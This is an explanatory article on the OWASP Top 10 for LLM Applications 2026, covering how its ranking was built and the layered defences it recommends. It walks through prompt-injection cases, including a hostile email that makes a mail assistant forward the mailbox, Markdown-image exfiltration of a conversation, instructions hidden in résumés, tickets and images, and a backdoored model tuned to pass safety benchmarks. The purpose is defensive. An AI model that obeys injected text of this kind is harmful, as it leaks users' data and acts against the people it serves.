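# The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications and the layered controls it recommends

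## What the list contains and how its ranking is made

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is a free list of the ten security risks that its community of contributors considers most critical in software built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. It defines each risk and gives some attack scenarios and recommended controls. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation best known for a similar list about web applications. Developers and security teams use its lists to decide what to fix first. The current edition dates from August 2026 and follows the 2023 edition and the 2025 edition, which was published in November 2024.

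An LLM application is software that sends text to a large language model and uses the reply. In a customer-service assistant, for example, the customer types a question, and the application sends it to the model with the company's standing instructions and perhaps a few documents it has looked up. The application then shows the answer or acts on it. Everything the model receives for one request is its context, and the developer's standing instructions are the system prompt. Many applications also offer the model tools, which are functions it can ask the application to run, such as reading mail or querying a database. An application that lets the model use tools over several steps with little supervision is usually called an agent.

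### Instructions and data in one stream

Ordinary software can keep its instructions separate from its data. Suppose a website looks up customers by name in a database. If the code is badly written, whatever a visitor types becomes part of the database command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL, the language these commands are written in, can make the database run it. This is called SQL injection, and parameterised queries reliably prevent it. The program sends the command and the name separately, and the database never executes the name, even if it contains SQL.

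Prompt injection has no complete cure, because a language model processes its context as one sequence of tokens, or small units of text. Eric (2026) points out in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a Chinese-language overview of the list, that this sequence does not separate the system prompt, the user's question and any retrieved documents by type. If a web page contains a sentence telling the reader to forward the user's mail, the model receives it in the same form as the developer's instructions. Training makes models tend to favour the developer's instructions but does not guarantee that they will. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs, another security company, that "every mitigation lowers probability without reaching zero". Steve Wilson, who founded the list, recalled in the same article that people at first wrongly thought prompt injection was like SQL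 injection and could largely be avoided with enough care.

The output of an LLM application is a problem too. An agent produces new behaviour on every run, as Larry Maccherone of the software company Lumenize told ReversingLabs, so a reviewer cannot approve its actions in advance the way they can with a conventional program. An LLM application therefore takes in text that may not be trustworthy and passes unchecked text to people, browsers, databases or other programs.

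### Three editions

Wilson produced the first draft in spring 2023, largely with ChatGPT. Volunteer experts turned it into version 1.0, released that August. Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* dates an interim version 0.5 to May 2023 and the corrected version 1.1 to October. According to Wilson, the risks were purely theoretical at that stage, so the list could be based only on judgement.

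The 2025 edition added two categories, System Prompt Leakage and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses. It also renamed Overreliance as Misinformation. *Day 6｜OWASP LLM Top 10 對照 GCP Security 控制項* (Fngi, 2026) describes this change as shifting the emphasis from users who trust the model too much to the false information the model produces.

In the 2026 edition, the first two entries kept their positions and the other eight moved. The document also grew from 46 pages to 122, according to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a comparison by a security-testing firm. This edition is the first to set limits on the list's scope. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the list covers the model as a component inside an application, while a separate OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025, covers the model as an actor with tools, memory and effects on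 other systems. The two lists still overlap, since Excessive Agency, which is mostly about tools, is third on the LLM list and refers readers to the agentic one.

The table lists the ten entries of the 2026 edition. Its 2023 column follows version 1.1. CrowdStrike's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications* describes each entry in that version.

| 2026 entry | What it means | 2025 edition | 2023 edition |
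|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | LLM01 | LLM01 |
| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | The application exposes personal, confidential or proprietary data through an unauthorised channel | LLM02 | LLM06 |
| LLM03 Excessive Agency | The model has more functions, permissions or freedom to act than its task needs, so a bad output causes damage | LLM06 | LLM08 |
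| LLM04 Supply Chain | A model, dataset or software package from outside is compromised or untrustworthy | LLM03 | LLM05, as Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |
| LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | Someone tampers with the data that shapes the model or its knowledge base, for instance to plant a backdoor | LLM04 | LLM03, as Training Data Poisoning |
| LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | Weak limits on use let an attacker halt the service, run up its bills or copy the model | LLM10 | LLM04 Model Denial of Service and LLM10 Model Theft, merged in 2025 |
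| LLM07 Misinformation | False or unsupported output looks credible enough to drive a decision or an automated action | LLM09 | LLM09, as Overreliance |
| LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | Outsiders extract or reconstruct instructions and other material that the application hides from users | LLM07, as System Prompt Leakage | No entry |
| LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in document retrieval leak data between users or let planted text into the context | LLM08 | No entry |
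| LLM10 Improper Output Handling | The application passes model output to a browser, database or shell without the checks that the destination requires | LLM05 | LLM02, as Insecure Output Handling |

Vector and Embedding Weaknesses applies to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the application finds relevant documents and adds them to the context before the model answers. To find them, it converts text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings. An attacker may be able to recover text from those numbers, or may plant a document in the collection for the search to retrieve.

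Model theft falls under Unbounded Consumption because someone who can query a model without limit can collect enough answers to train an imitation. The table has no row for Insecure Plugin Design, LLM07 in the 2023 edition, because the 2025 edition dropped it as a separate entry. Excessive Agency now covers much of the same subject, which is what a plugin is allowed to do on the model's behalf.

System Prompt Leakage also became broader when it was renamed. According to *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026), hidden context can include developer instructions, retrieved policies, user roles, permission models and descriptions of available tools. Other entries expanded but kept their names. Prompt Injection now includes instructions hidden in images, audio and video. Improper Output Handling covers programs that automatically fetch any link in the model's reply, which can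 leak data because the web address itself can contain stolen information.

Because of the reshuffling, the same number can refer to different risks in different editions. LLM06 was Sensitive Information Disclosure in 2023, Excessive Agency in 2025 and is Unbounded Consumption in 2026. Only LLM01 has kept the same meaning throughout. The sample record in the documentation of *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset labelled with the 2025 numbers, is tagged LLM01 and LLM06, for prompt injection and excessive agency. A reader using the 2026 list would take LLM06 to mean unbounded consumption. OWASP's website added to the confusion for a while. Eric found that on 12 August 2026 the project's landing page still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, although the new one was already available elsewhere on the site.

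### How votes and incidents become a ranking

Every edition before 2026 was based on expert judgement alone. For the 2026 edition, the project kept the expert vote and added a second measure, a record of real incidents.

Hundreds of practitioners voted, and their vote carries three-quarters of the weight in the ranking. For the other quarter, the project gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built classifiers, which are programs that read each record and assign it to a category. The classifiers placed 6,639 of the incidents, and the other 1,075, about 14%, had too little detail to categorize.

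ReversingLabs reports that the project leads gave the data only a quarter of the weight because the list is a consensus product, and one noisy year of data should not be able to overturn the judgement of people who work on these systems. A quarter is still enough to move an entry noticeably when the data and expert opinion differ widely. Wilson said this was the first time in three years that there was enough data to count at all.

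Published accounts of the method give these weights but no formula for turning votes and incident counts into scores. An invented example shows what the weights would do under the simplest rule. Give each entry a vote score and an incident score, both between 0 and 1, and combine them:

score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents

An entry with the top vote score and no incidents gets 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75. An entry with a vote score of 0.2 and the highest possible incident score gets 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.40, so it ranks well below the first despite its incident score. An entry that trails in the vote can overtake another only if its lead in incident score is more than three times its deficit in vote score. Incident scores can differ by at most 1, so no incident data can overcome a vote lead of more than 1/3.

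The published order makes it unlikely that OWASP averaged ranks instead of scores. Prompt Injection came first in the vote but would have fallen outside the top ten on incidents alone, so its average rank would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. OWASP says the vote and the data fully agree on Sensitive Information Disclosure. If that entry ranked second on both, its average would be 2, and it would head the list. Either the scores reflected how far ahead Prompt Injection was in the vote, or someone adjusted the result by hand. Citadelo's remark that expert opinion kept Prompt Injection on top is consistent with both explanations.

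Unbounded Consumption rose four places, the largest climb on the list, although Invicti says Excessive Agency climbed the most, and that entry rose three. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a security vendor's commentary, attributes the four-place rise to the practitioners' vote and not to the incidents. Improper Output Handling fell five places, the furthest of any entry, but this doesn't necessarily mean it is less of a risk. The list has only ten places, and Advait Patel, a security engineer whom ReversingLabs interviewed, said the entry dropped because other risks on the list were more urgent.

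### Why prompt injection has so few incidents

OWASP attributes the gap between prompt injection's high rank in the vote and its few recorded incidents to a "defense effect". Teams work hard to prevent injection, so few clean exploits reach a public database. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's conclusion that the published numbers understate the threat because experienced teams are already putting resources into preventing it.

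Effective defences may well explain the low count, but the count alone cannot establish this, because it would also be low if the danger seldom materialised. Better evidence would be incident rates in poorly defended applications, or a count that falls as spending on defences rises. Other statements about the same threat also cast doubt on the explanation. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Invicti concludes from the low count that defences are working, yet it describes injection through images, audio and video as mostly undefended. If these statements are right, successful defence is unlikely to be the whole reason for the gap.

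The choice of databases may also be part of the explanation. A vulnerability database mainly lists flaws in named products, so that users know what to patch. When a malicious email manipulates a company's in-house assistant, there may be no product to list, and the company has little reason to publicise the incident. It also won't always know what happened, since the instruction the model followed may be in one of thousands of documents.

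A single incident can fit several categories on the list. Citadelo describes an assistant that is meant to summarise email but can also send it. Suppose an attacker emails the user, and hidden text in the message makes the assistant send the contents of the mailbox to an outside address. The cause is prompt injection (LLM01), excessive agency makes the damage possible, and the outcome is disclosure of sensitive information (LLM02). If a classifier labels each incident only by its outcome, this one counts only towards LLM02. Many such cases would push prompt injection down the incident ranking even if it had caused all of them.

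Databases of AI harms tend to record more about what happened than how it happened, because outsiders can see a harm but often can't see its technical cause. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, who reviewed more than 750 entries in the AI Incident Database, define AI incidents as events that harm individuals and society. ReversingLabs does not name the harm database that OWASP used, but it probably also holds more detail about outcomes than causes.

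*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* uses a different filing rule that allows several labels per record, so the email case could count under all three headings. It also defines incidents broadly, including real break-ins, published software flaws, laboratory demonstrations and one record for each type of test in garak, NVIDIA's tool for scanning models for weaknesses. Counting this way would favour the attacks researchers like to demonstrate, so prompt injection would probably rank high. One release of the dataset held 7,725 records, close to OWASP's 7,714, but its documentation does not say that OWASP used it for the ranking. Because an entry's position can depend heavily on the filing rule, an outsider who doesn't know which rule OWASP's classifiers followed cannot tell how much of the prompt injection gap is due to defences and how much to the way incidents were filed.

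### Why misinformation has so many

By contrast, practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident record. This was the widest gap between the two rankings on the list. Misinformation finished seventh, two places higher than in the 2025 edition.

OWASP thinks voters have not caught up with how applications now use models. A wrong answer used to mislead the person who read it, but now it may trigger a tool, end up in production code or steer another agent, and so become a wrong action. Mend.io's simpler explanation is that security people think about attackers, but many of the recorded failures involved no attacker. They happened because something downstream relied on a model's wrong output.

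If OWASP is right, a good share of the misinformation incidents should involve automated action, whereas on Mend.io's account they could just as well be ordinary cases of people believing a chatbot. A breakdown of the incidents would help to decide between the two. Mend.io also says the record shows that failures without an attacker are the most expensive, but a count of incidents doesn't measure their cost.

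That difference between frequency and severity may by itself account for much of the gap. Practitioners voting on which risks are most critical presumably consider how bad the worst case would be. In an incident count, a fabricated quotation and a stolen customer database each count once. If so, the votes and the incident record could both be right, since they measure different things.

Filing incidents by outcome would also inflate this entry and shrink prompt injection. People can easily notice a false public statement and report it without a technical investigation, so an AI-harm database will collect many of them. The number in OWASP's corpus depends on how much of the corpus came from that database and how much came from the vulnerability databases.

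OWASP interprets the two gaps unevenly. It concludes that the record understates the danger when there is little evidence, and that the voters understated it when there is a lot. Each interpretation is reasonable on its own, but together they mean that no result on either entry would have counted as a reason to worry less.

Excessive Agency's high ranking is better supported, since both opinion and incidents put it there. In OWASP's (2026) announcement of the new edition, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk on which judgement and record agree most clearly. Agreement between two measures with different faults strengthens the case but doesn't settle it, because the surge of interest in agents could have raised both the votes and the number of reports. Maccherone, who disputes the ranking, told ReversingLabs that a system needs agency to find and repair its own faults,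 and that restricting it for safety makes the system less capable and less secure. This objection is more to how people may respond to the ranking than to the evidence behind it.

The people who vote also have commercial interests. Wilson is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, which sells security software. In *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...*, Constantin (2026) advises reading Wilson's commentary on the list with both roles in mind. The same caution applies to vendor commentaries, which supply much of the public detail about the method.

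### Entry points, amplifiers and impacts

The 2026 edition also includes a diagram that arranges the risks by their role in an attack. Eric describes it as three concentric rings. The outer ring holds the entry points. The middle ring holds amplifiers, which turn a small success into a large one, and the centre holds three impacts, or resulting harms.

Four entries sit in the middle ring: Excessive Agency, Hidden Context Exposure, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses and Improper Output Handling. Eric does not place each of the other six, but their definitions suggest that prompt injection, a compromised supply chain and poisoned data are ways an attack gets in, while disclosed information, misinformation and runaway consumption are results. The attack on the mail-sending assistant crosses all three rings. It starts with an injected instruction, uses a permission the assistant should not have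 had and ends with the loss of the mailbox, so it is hard to file under one heading. Because one attack can span several entries, a count that treats the ten as separate kinds of event records only part of some attacks.

Some entries, including all four amplifiers, belong to more than one ring, and the diagram marks them with dashed outlines. Excessive Agency, for example, can also be an entry point when a tool that the model has called before turns out to be malicious. According to a note on the diagram, some supply chain attacks skip the middle ring and cause harm directly.

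In the diagram, attacks run from the outer ring inwards and defence runs from the centre outwards. Eric concludes that a team cannot tell from the numbered order which entry to deal with first. The team has to decide which impact would be worst for its own system, then work outwards through the amplifiers and entry points that lead to it.

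## Controls on what the model reads and writes

OWASP groups its recommended controls by risk, but they apply at successive stages of building and running an application. Some apply before anyone uses the application, when a team chooses a model and loads documents. Others act on the text that goes into the model or the reply that comes out.

### Before the request

A team can't read a downloaded model the way it reads source code. In the 2025 edition, OWASP (2024) calls models "binary black boxes" and warns that the documentation published with them does not guarantee where they came from. It recommends using only verifiable sources and checking signatures and file hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. It changes if the file does, so a team with the publisher's hash can detect a swapped or altered copy. The team has to do this check before the application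 loads the model, because some model files can run malicious code when loaded. OWASP also recommends keeping a signed inventory of the software components around the model, so that the team can quickly find out whether a reported flaw affects it.

These checks show that a file is the one the publisher released, but not that the publisher is honest. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker fine-tunes a popular open model so that it scores well on safety benchmarks but misbehaves on particular triggers, then publishes it with what would be a valid hash. OWASP therefore also recommends attacking a candidate model in tests built around the team's intended use, though testers can easily miss a trigger they have no reason to try.

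To counter data poisoning, OWASP advises teams to record where training data came from and how it has changed, keep old versions of datasets, and look for anomalies in the data and in the model's behaviour. Teams can use a version history to find records that someone altered, but not to tell whether a record was true to begin with. They should also mask personal data before training, because access rules on the original files don't protect what the model has memorised.

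Eric points out that compromised components and poisoned data persist from one request to the next, so checking permissions on a single request can't replace checking where the components and data came from. The same is true of retrieved documents. Invicti notes that an injected instruction in a document collection or an assistant's long-term memory outlasts the session, and it can affect every later request in which the model reads it. The team needs to control who can add or edit documents and be able to remove a bad one. OWASP suggests storing information from users in a searchable database instead of training the model on it, so the team can correct it without retraining.

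Document search must also enforce each user's access rights. According to Eric, the core control for Vector and Embedding Weaknesses in the 2026 edition is a permission-aware database. Suppose a company's assistant can search the holiday policy and the salary files. Each stored passage has a record of who may read it, and before the model receives the results, the search removes any passage the user may not read. If the application retrieves everything and tells the model to keep salaries confidential, one successful prompt injection can expose them.

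This control fails if the database holds an outdated copy of the permissions, or if the application searches with its own broad access rights instead of the user's. It also does not protect against a poisoned document that the user is allowed to read.

### On the way in

The system prompt is the control that takes the least effort to set up. OWASP recommends using it to define the model's role and limits, keep it to specific tasks and tell it to ignore attempts to change its core instructions. *Defending the prompt*, an SC Media article from a series produced with the OWASP project, calls this the "first and most effective control point". That is hard to reconcile with OWASP's warning that the model may not follow such restrictions and that prompt injection can bypass them. A clear role does help keep the model on topic, for example when a user asks a travel assistant a legal question. It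 is less reliable against an attacker, because the model may follow the attacker's text instead of the system prompt.

Input filters try to remove hostile text before the model reads it. Simple ones search for known phrases, while semantic filters judge what a passage means. OWASP's scenarios include several ways round them:

- The attacker writes in another language or in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits.
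- The attacker splits an instruction across a résumé so that no single part looks suspicious.
- The attacker hides the instruction in an image.

Some injections aren't hostile, so a filter that looks for malicious wording won't catch them. In another scenario, a company puts an instruction in a job advertisement to identify applications written with AI. An applicant unaware of this asks a model to tailor their résumé, and the model follows the instruction.

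The application can also mark external content, for example by placing a web page between tags that label it as untrusted data. A model trained to respect such tags is less likely to follow instructions between them. But the tags are part of the model's input text, so nothing forces the model to respect them, and an attacker can imitate the closing tag.

It is safer to mark text as untrusted according to who could have written it. *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column by the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, quotes the 2026 edition on attackers who plant text in issue trackers, feedback forms and support tickets. Staff trust these channels, but people with few privileges can write to them. A developer's assistant that reads such a ticket acts with the developer's access and may copy out code that the attacker could not have opened. An application that marks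 only web pages as untrusted would miss this attack.

These measures all reduce the chance of a successful injection but do not eliminate it. According to OWASP, fine-tuning (further training on specialised data) does not fully solve the problem either.

### What stacked filters add

Adding filters can catch attacks that one filter misses, but how much this helps depends on whether the filters miss the same attacks. Suppose an application passes 10,000 hostile messages through three filters, each of which would miss 10% of them on its own.

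If the errors are independent, the first filter lets through 1,000 messages, the second lets through 100 of those and the third lets through 10:

10,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10

If all three filters miss the same messages, the second and third catch nothing new, and 1,000 get through. If the second and third each miss half of what reaches them, 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 250 get through. Real filters probably miss many of the same messages, because their makers learn from the same published attacks and one trick, such as an unusual encoding, can defeat several filters at once. Adding a filter that works differently should therefore help more than another of the same kind.

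Even in the best case, ten misses in 10,000, each message has a 0.1% chance of getting through. At that rate, an attacker who sends 1,000 different messages has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

More filters also mean more false alarms. Suppose the same application receives 1,000,000 harmless messages, each filter wrongly flags 1% of them, and the application blocks whatever any filter flags. It blocks 10,000 harmless messages if the filters all flag the same ones, and about 29,700 if their errors are independent. Independence therefore helps the filters catch more attacks but also makes them block more harmless messages. In the independent case the application also blocks 9,990 hostile messages, so about three-quarters of what it blocks is harmless.

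OWASP's 2025 entry on prompt injection recommends filters but gives no catch rates or false-alarm rates for them. A team testing its own or a vendor's filters needs both figures, since a filter that blocks everything catches every attack but also blocks every legitimate request. For a model trained to resist injection, the equivalent figures are how often it follows the injected text and how often it still completes the user's task. Results also depend on the test attacks, since defences that stop most of a fixed set of known attacks generally stop fewer once attackers adapt to them.

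### Why hidden instructions must not hold secrets

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* tells developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control, because the model can be prompted to repeat its context. Passwords and other credentials should stay out of the system prompt. For instance, if the application needs a key to query a weather service, ordinary code can attach the key when it makes the call, so the model doesn't need it. The 2026 edition extends this advice to all hidden context, which developers should assume outsiders can discover.

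OWASP recommends making the system prompt hard for users to reach, but an attacker may not need its exact wording. According to *LLM07:2025 システムプロンプトの漏洩 (System Prompt Leakage)*, a Japanese translation of the 2025 entry, someone can work out many of the prompt's restrictions by sending messages and watching how the model responds. A filter that searches replies for passages from the system prompt won't prevent this, and it can also miss a translation or paraphrase.

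According to the translated entry, the real fault is leaving authorisation to the model. Suppose a system prompt lets only administrators approve refunds above €500. An attacker who learns this rule will claim to be an administrator, and the model has no reliable way to check. If the refund system looks up the user's role itself, knowing the rule helps the attacker very little. Leaked instructions can still make other attacks easier, since an attacker who reads a description of the available tools knows what to ask for. Invicti reports that the 2026 edition grades such exposures from informational to critical, depending on what they enable.

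### On the way out

Controls on output can be stricter than controls on input, because the developer knows where the reply is going and what that destination accepts. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns that trusting model output can give users indirect access to functions they should not control. Most of the remedies are old, and tianpan.co's *Output As Payload* (2026) compares OWASP's advice on this risk to a web-application primer from 2010.

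The simplest control is to validate the format of the model's output in ordinary code. If the model sorts support tickets into five categories, the program accepts the five category names and rejects everything else, including a paragraph of injected text. This limits what an attacker can make the model pass on, but a valid answer can still be wrong. If instructions injected into a résumé cause a model to score it 9 out of 10, that score passes any check that it is a number from 1 to 10. Free text, such as a summary, has even less format to check.

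Text that goes to another program needs encoding for that destination. In a web page, an angle bracket can open a tag that contains a script. If the application shows a reply without encoding it, an attacker who controls part of the reply can run a script in the user's browser, which is called cross-site scripting. HTML encoding replaces the bracket with a code that the browser displays as a plain character. This encoding protects only web pages and may do nothing elsewhere. A command shell gives special meaning to different characters, and the 2026 edition adds terminals, where certain control sequences can change what appears on the screen.

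OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* recommends parameterised queries for databases. When the developer writes the command, these prevent a malicious value in a name field from changing it, whether the model extracted the value from an email or a visitor typed it. In one of OWASP's scenarios, however, the model writes the whole query, and a user asks for one that deletes every table. Parameters can't help there because the command itself is harmful. The application has to check the type of command or give the model a fixed set of queries to choose from.

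### The summary that leaks a conversation

One of OWASP's prompt injection scenarios shows how an ordinary display feature can leak data. A user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, and the page contains hidden instructions. The attack then runs as follows:

1. The hidden text tells the model to include an image in its summary and to put the conversation into the image's web address.
2. The model writes the image in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. The address points to the attacker's server and ends with an encoded copy of the conversation.
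3. The chat window converts the Markdown into an image, and the browser automatically requests it from that address.
4. The attacker's server records the request and, with it, the conversation.

The user doesn't have to click anything and may see only a broken image. Several output controls would miss this. A format check passes a summary that contains an image, because that may be valid output. HTML encoding before the Markdown conversion doesn't help either, because Markdown's image notation contains no angle brackets.

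An allowlist of image hosts, enforced when the application displays the reply, stops the leak. tianpan.co recommends removing or rewriting any image whose host is not on the list. The browser then never contacts the attacker's server, even though the model followed the injected instructions. A Content Security Policy, which is sent with a web page and limits where the page may load content from, can enforce the same rule in the browser. OWASP recommends a strict policy against cross-site scripting, but to stop this leak the policy must restrict images as well as scripts.

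Archestra's *Data exfiltration via Markdown image tags* describes a further option, in which the company's own server fetches every image and passes it to the user. The server accepts only hosts on an allowlist and strips the query string, the part of an address after a question mark, where an attacker would typically put stolen data. The allowlist is the more important of these two checks, because without it the server would contact the attacker on the user's behalf, and the data could be in another part of the address that the server doesn't strip.

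If a host on the allowlist lets any customer see requests for their own images, an attacker can open an account there and read the data in those requests. Ordinary links also remain a risk, since a user may click one that carries the same data.

### Checking claims before anyone acts on them

A false statement can pass every control described so far, because it contains no code and needs no special permission. Eric notes that it takes effect when a person trusts it or a program relies on it. Invicti gives the example of a developer's assistant that invents a security flaw and files an urgent ticket about it, on which an engineer wastes three hours. The ticket would be in the correct format, so a format check would not catch the error.

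OWASP's 2025 edition recommends asking the model for citations and checking whether its answer is grounded in the retrieved documents. Ordinary code can confirm that a cited document exists and that a quoted sentence appears in it. A person or another model must judge whether the sentence supports the conclusion, and the second model can also make mistakes. If someone has poisoned the source, an answer that follows it faithfully will be false even if it passes these checks.

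Models sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist, and OWASP warns that developers may download malware as a result. Before installing a recommended package, the developer needs to compare its name with a list of packages the company has approved. Finding the name in a public registry is not enough, because an attacker may already have registered it.

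## Limits on what the application can do when the model fails

Some hostile text will get past the filters, and some false answers will pass every check. The 2026 edition, as quoted by Invicti, therefore advises developers to build the system so that "when the model is fooled – and it will be – nothing important breaks". This means putting limits in ordinary code, account permissions and the systems the application calls. A model that follows an attacker's instructions can still request a harmful action, but these limits determine whether the action is carried out.

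Mend.io notes that most of this work is familiar to security teams, which have used narrow permissions, spending limits and human sign-off for twenty years. Knowing where to apply these controls may be harder. Mend.io says few companies have a reliable inventory of which of their AI components can take actions and what they can access.

### Functions, permissions and autonomy

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives three causes of the risk: too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy.

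A tool has too many functions when it can do more than the task requires. A developer who wants an assistant to read documents may pick a ready-made tool that can also change and delete them, or may leave a tool from an early trial connected. OWASP recommends giving the model few tools, each with few functions, and avoiding open-ended ones. If an application has to write a file, a tool that can only write files is safer than one that runs any shell command, because a manipulated model could use the shell tool to run other commands.

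Permissions are what other systems allow the tool to do. A tool that looks up products needs only read access to the product table, so its database account should have no other rights. The database enforces this limit, even if a bug in the tool lets other commands through. OWASP also recommends that tools act under the user's own identity. If an assistant opens documents through a service account with access to everyone's files, an attacker who controls the model can reach files that the user could not open. With OAuth, a standard for granting an application limited access to an account, the user can sign in and give the tool only the rights it needs.

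An application has too much autonomy when it takes high-impact actions without anyone confirming them. OWASP recommends that the tool, or the system behind it, require human approval for these actions. For example, a function that publishes social media posts should wait for the user's approval. If the approval requirement were only in the system prompt, an injected instruction could override it.

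Complete mediation means that the system carrying out a request checks it against the access rules every time. Choosing an agent's tools in advance does not achieve this. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes giving an agent a tool from authorising how the agent uses it. An agent may have good reason to hold a payment tool, but someone still has to decide whether it may pay a particular amount to a particular account. Constantin reports that Wilson recommends a policy enforcement point, a component between the model and everything downstream that can apply such rules.

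Even with complete mediation, an access check normally establishes only that the user has the right to do something, not that they asked for it. If an injected instruction makes an assistant email the user's files to a stranger, the request may pass every check because the user is allowed to email those files to anyone.

OWASP lists logging and rate limits separately because they limit the damage from excessive agency without preventing it. A log helps a team find an unwanted action and respond to it. A rate limit slows a series of such actions, which gives the team more time to notice them, but neither control helps much when the first action does the harm.

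### The mailbox assistant, one control at a time

OWASP illustrates these controls with the email summariser whose tool can also send messages. In OWASP's version, a hostile email makes the model search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker.

The table assumes that the injection always works. Each row adds one control to the original design and leaves everything else unchanged.

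| Control added | What happens to the stolen mail | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| None | It reaches the attacker | Anything the tool and the login allow |
| A log of every action | It reaches the attacker | Use the data before anyone reads the log |
| A limit of ten outgoing emails an hour | The first ten emails reach the attacker | Pack many messages into one email |
| The user's own identity | It reaches the attacker, because the user may send mail | Search this mailbox, but not a colleague's |
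| User approval of every outgoing email | It waits for the user, who can refuse | Hide data in a reply the user expects to send |
| A tool that can only read | The model has no function for sending it | Exploit a flaw in the tool, since its login can still send |
| A read-only login | The mail server refuses to send it | Use another tool that can pass data out, such as one that opens web addresses |

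The last three rows are OWASP's fixes, one for each cause of excessive agency. A summariser works just as well with both a read-only tool and a read-only login, and the login still protects the user if the tool has a flaw. Approving each action takes the user's attention, so requiring approval makes little sense for an assistant that has no reason to send mail.

Even if the model has read-only access, an attacker can still influence the summary. The injected text might make the model leave out a fraud warning or report that a supplier has new bank details. It could also make the model search old mail and leak what it finds through an image address, unless the application restricts image hosts.

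Read access can be narrower too. An assistant that summarises new mail doesn't need the archive. If the application passes the model only today's messages, an injected instruction can't reach last year's contracts. The application can also summarise each message in a separate model call and use ordinary code to put the summaries in a list, so that a hostile email can distort only its own summary. This is a simple version of the map-reduce pattern that *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends for untrusted documents.

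### Tasks that need broad access

Many people want an assistant that does more than summarise. In *Agentic Email*, Fowler (2026) says he has heard of several people who let an agent read all their mail, answer some of it without asking and arrange their meetings. Such an agent has to read private messages, take in text from strangers and send replies, and the attack on the mailbox requires nothing more. Removing its ability to send would make it much safer but defeat its purpose, so Maccherone's objection to restricting agency is somewhat persuasive here.

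Human approval lets the agent keep its access, but it depends on people reading what they approve. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may let unsafe actions through. If someone reviews 40 emails a day for 250 working days, and only one of those 10,000 emails is hostile, they have probably got used to clicking "send" by the time it appears. Reviewing is harder through a voice interface, and even a careful reader can miss data hidden in non-printing characters.

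Wilson would reserve approval for actions that are hard to reverse, so reviewers would have fewer requests to read. The team must then decide which actions can go ahead unreviewed, which is easy to get wrong. For example, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker could use an internal email to ask an employee to approve a security-sensitive action or ignore an alert, even though such email may look safe because the data stays inside the company.

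### Fixing the plan before reading the data

A different approach is to decide what the agent will do before it reads anything an attacker could have written. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. Besides map-reduce, they describe five designs that work towards this, each of which gives up some flexibility:

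- An action selector lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results.
- Plan-then-execute lets the model see results, but only after it has committed to a list of actions.
- The dual LLM pattern uses one model that plans and calls tools without seeing untrusted text, and another that reads the text but has no tools. The planning model refers to the other's output by a variable name and never sees the contents.
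- Code-then-execute extends this by having the planning model write a complete program, which then runs on the untrusted data.
- Context minimisation removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply, so that instructions in the prompt can't affect the wording.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. Under plan-then-execute, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. A hostile calendar entry can't add a second recipient or another action, but it can change what the email says.

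Other requests leave more room for attack, such as the paper's example of an instruction to reply to an email with whatever information the sender wants. The plan has to include searching the mailbox and answering the sender, so a hostile sender can ask for something confidential. Fixing the sequence of actions in advance doesn't prevent this, because the attacker needs the same sequence as the user. The application also needs a rule about which data may go to whom, or a person who checks the reply.

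CaMeL, a code-then-execute design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, can enforce such rules. It tracks which data each value came from and checks a policy before each tool call. For instance, a policy can block an email that contains private data if the recipient has no right to read it.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured how well CaMeL works when several agents share a task. They adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks in which some of the data contains injected instructions. A coordinating agent handed parts of each task to specialised agents. Across five models, with 949 attack cases for each, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it.

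All the remaining successful attacks happened when one agent passed work to another. In a separate demonstration, a user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained an injected instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent copied the summary and the injected instruction into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the email. The researchers then built a version that passes instructions and data through separate channels, and no attack on the benchmark succeeded against it.

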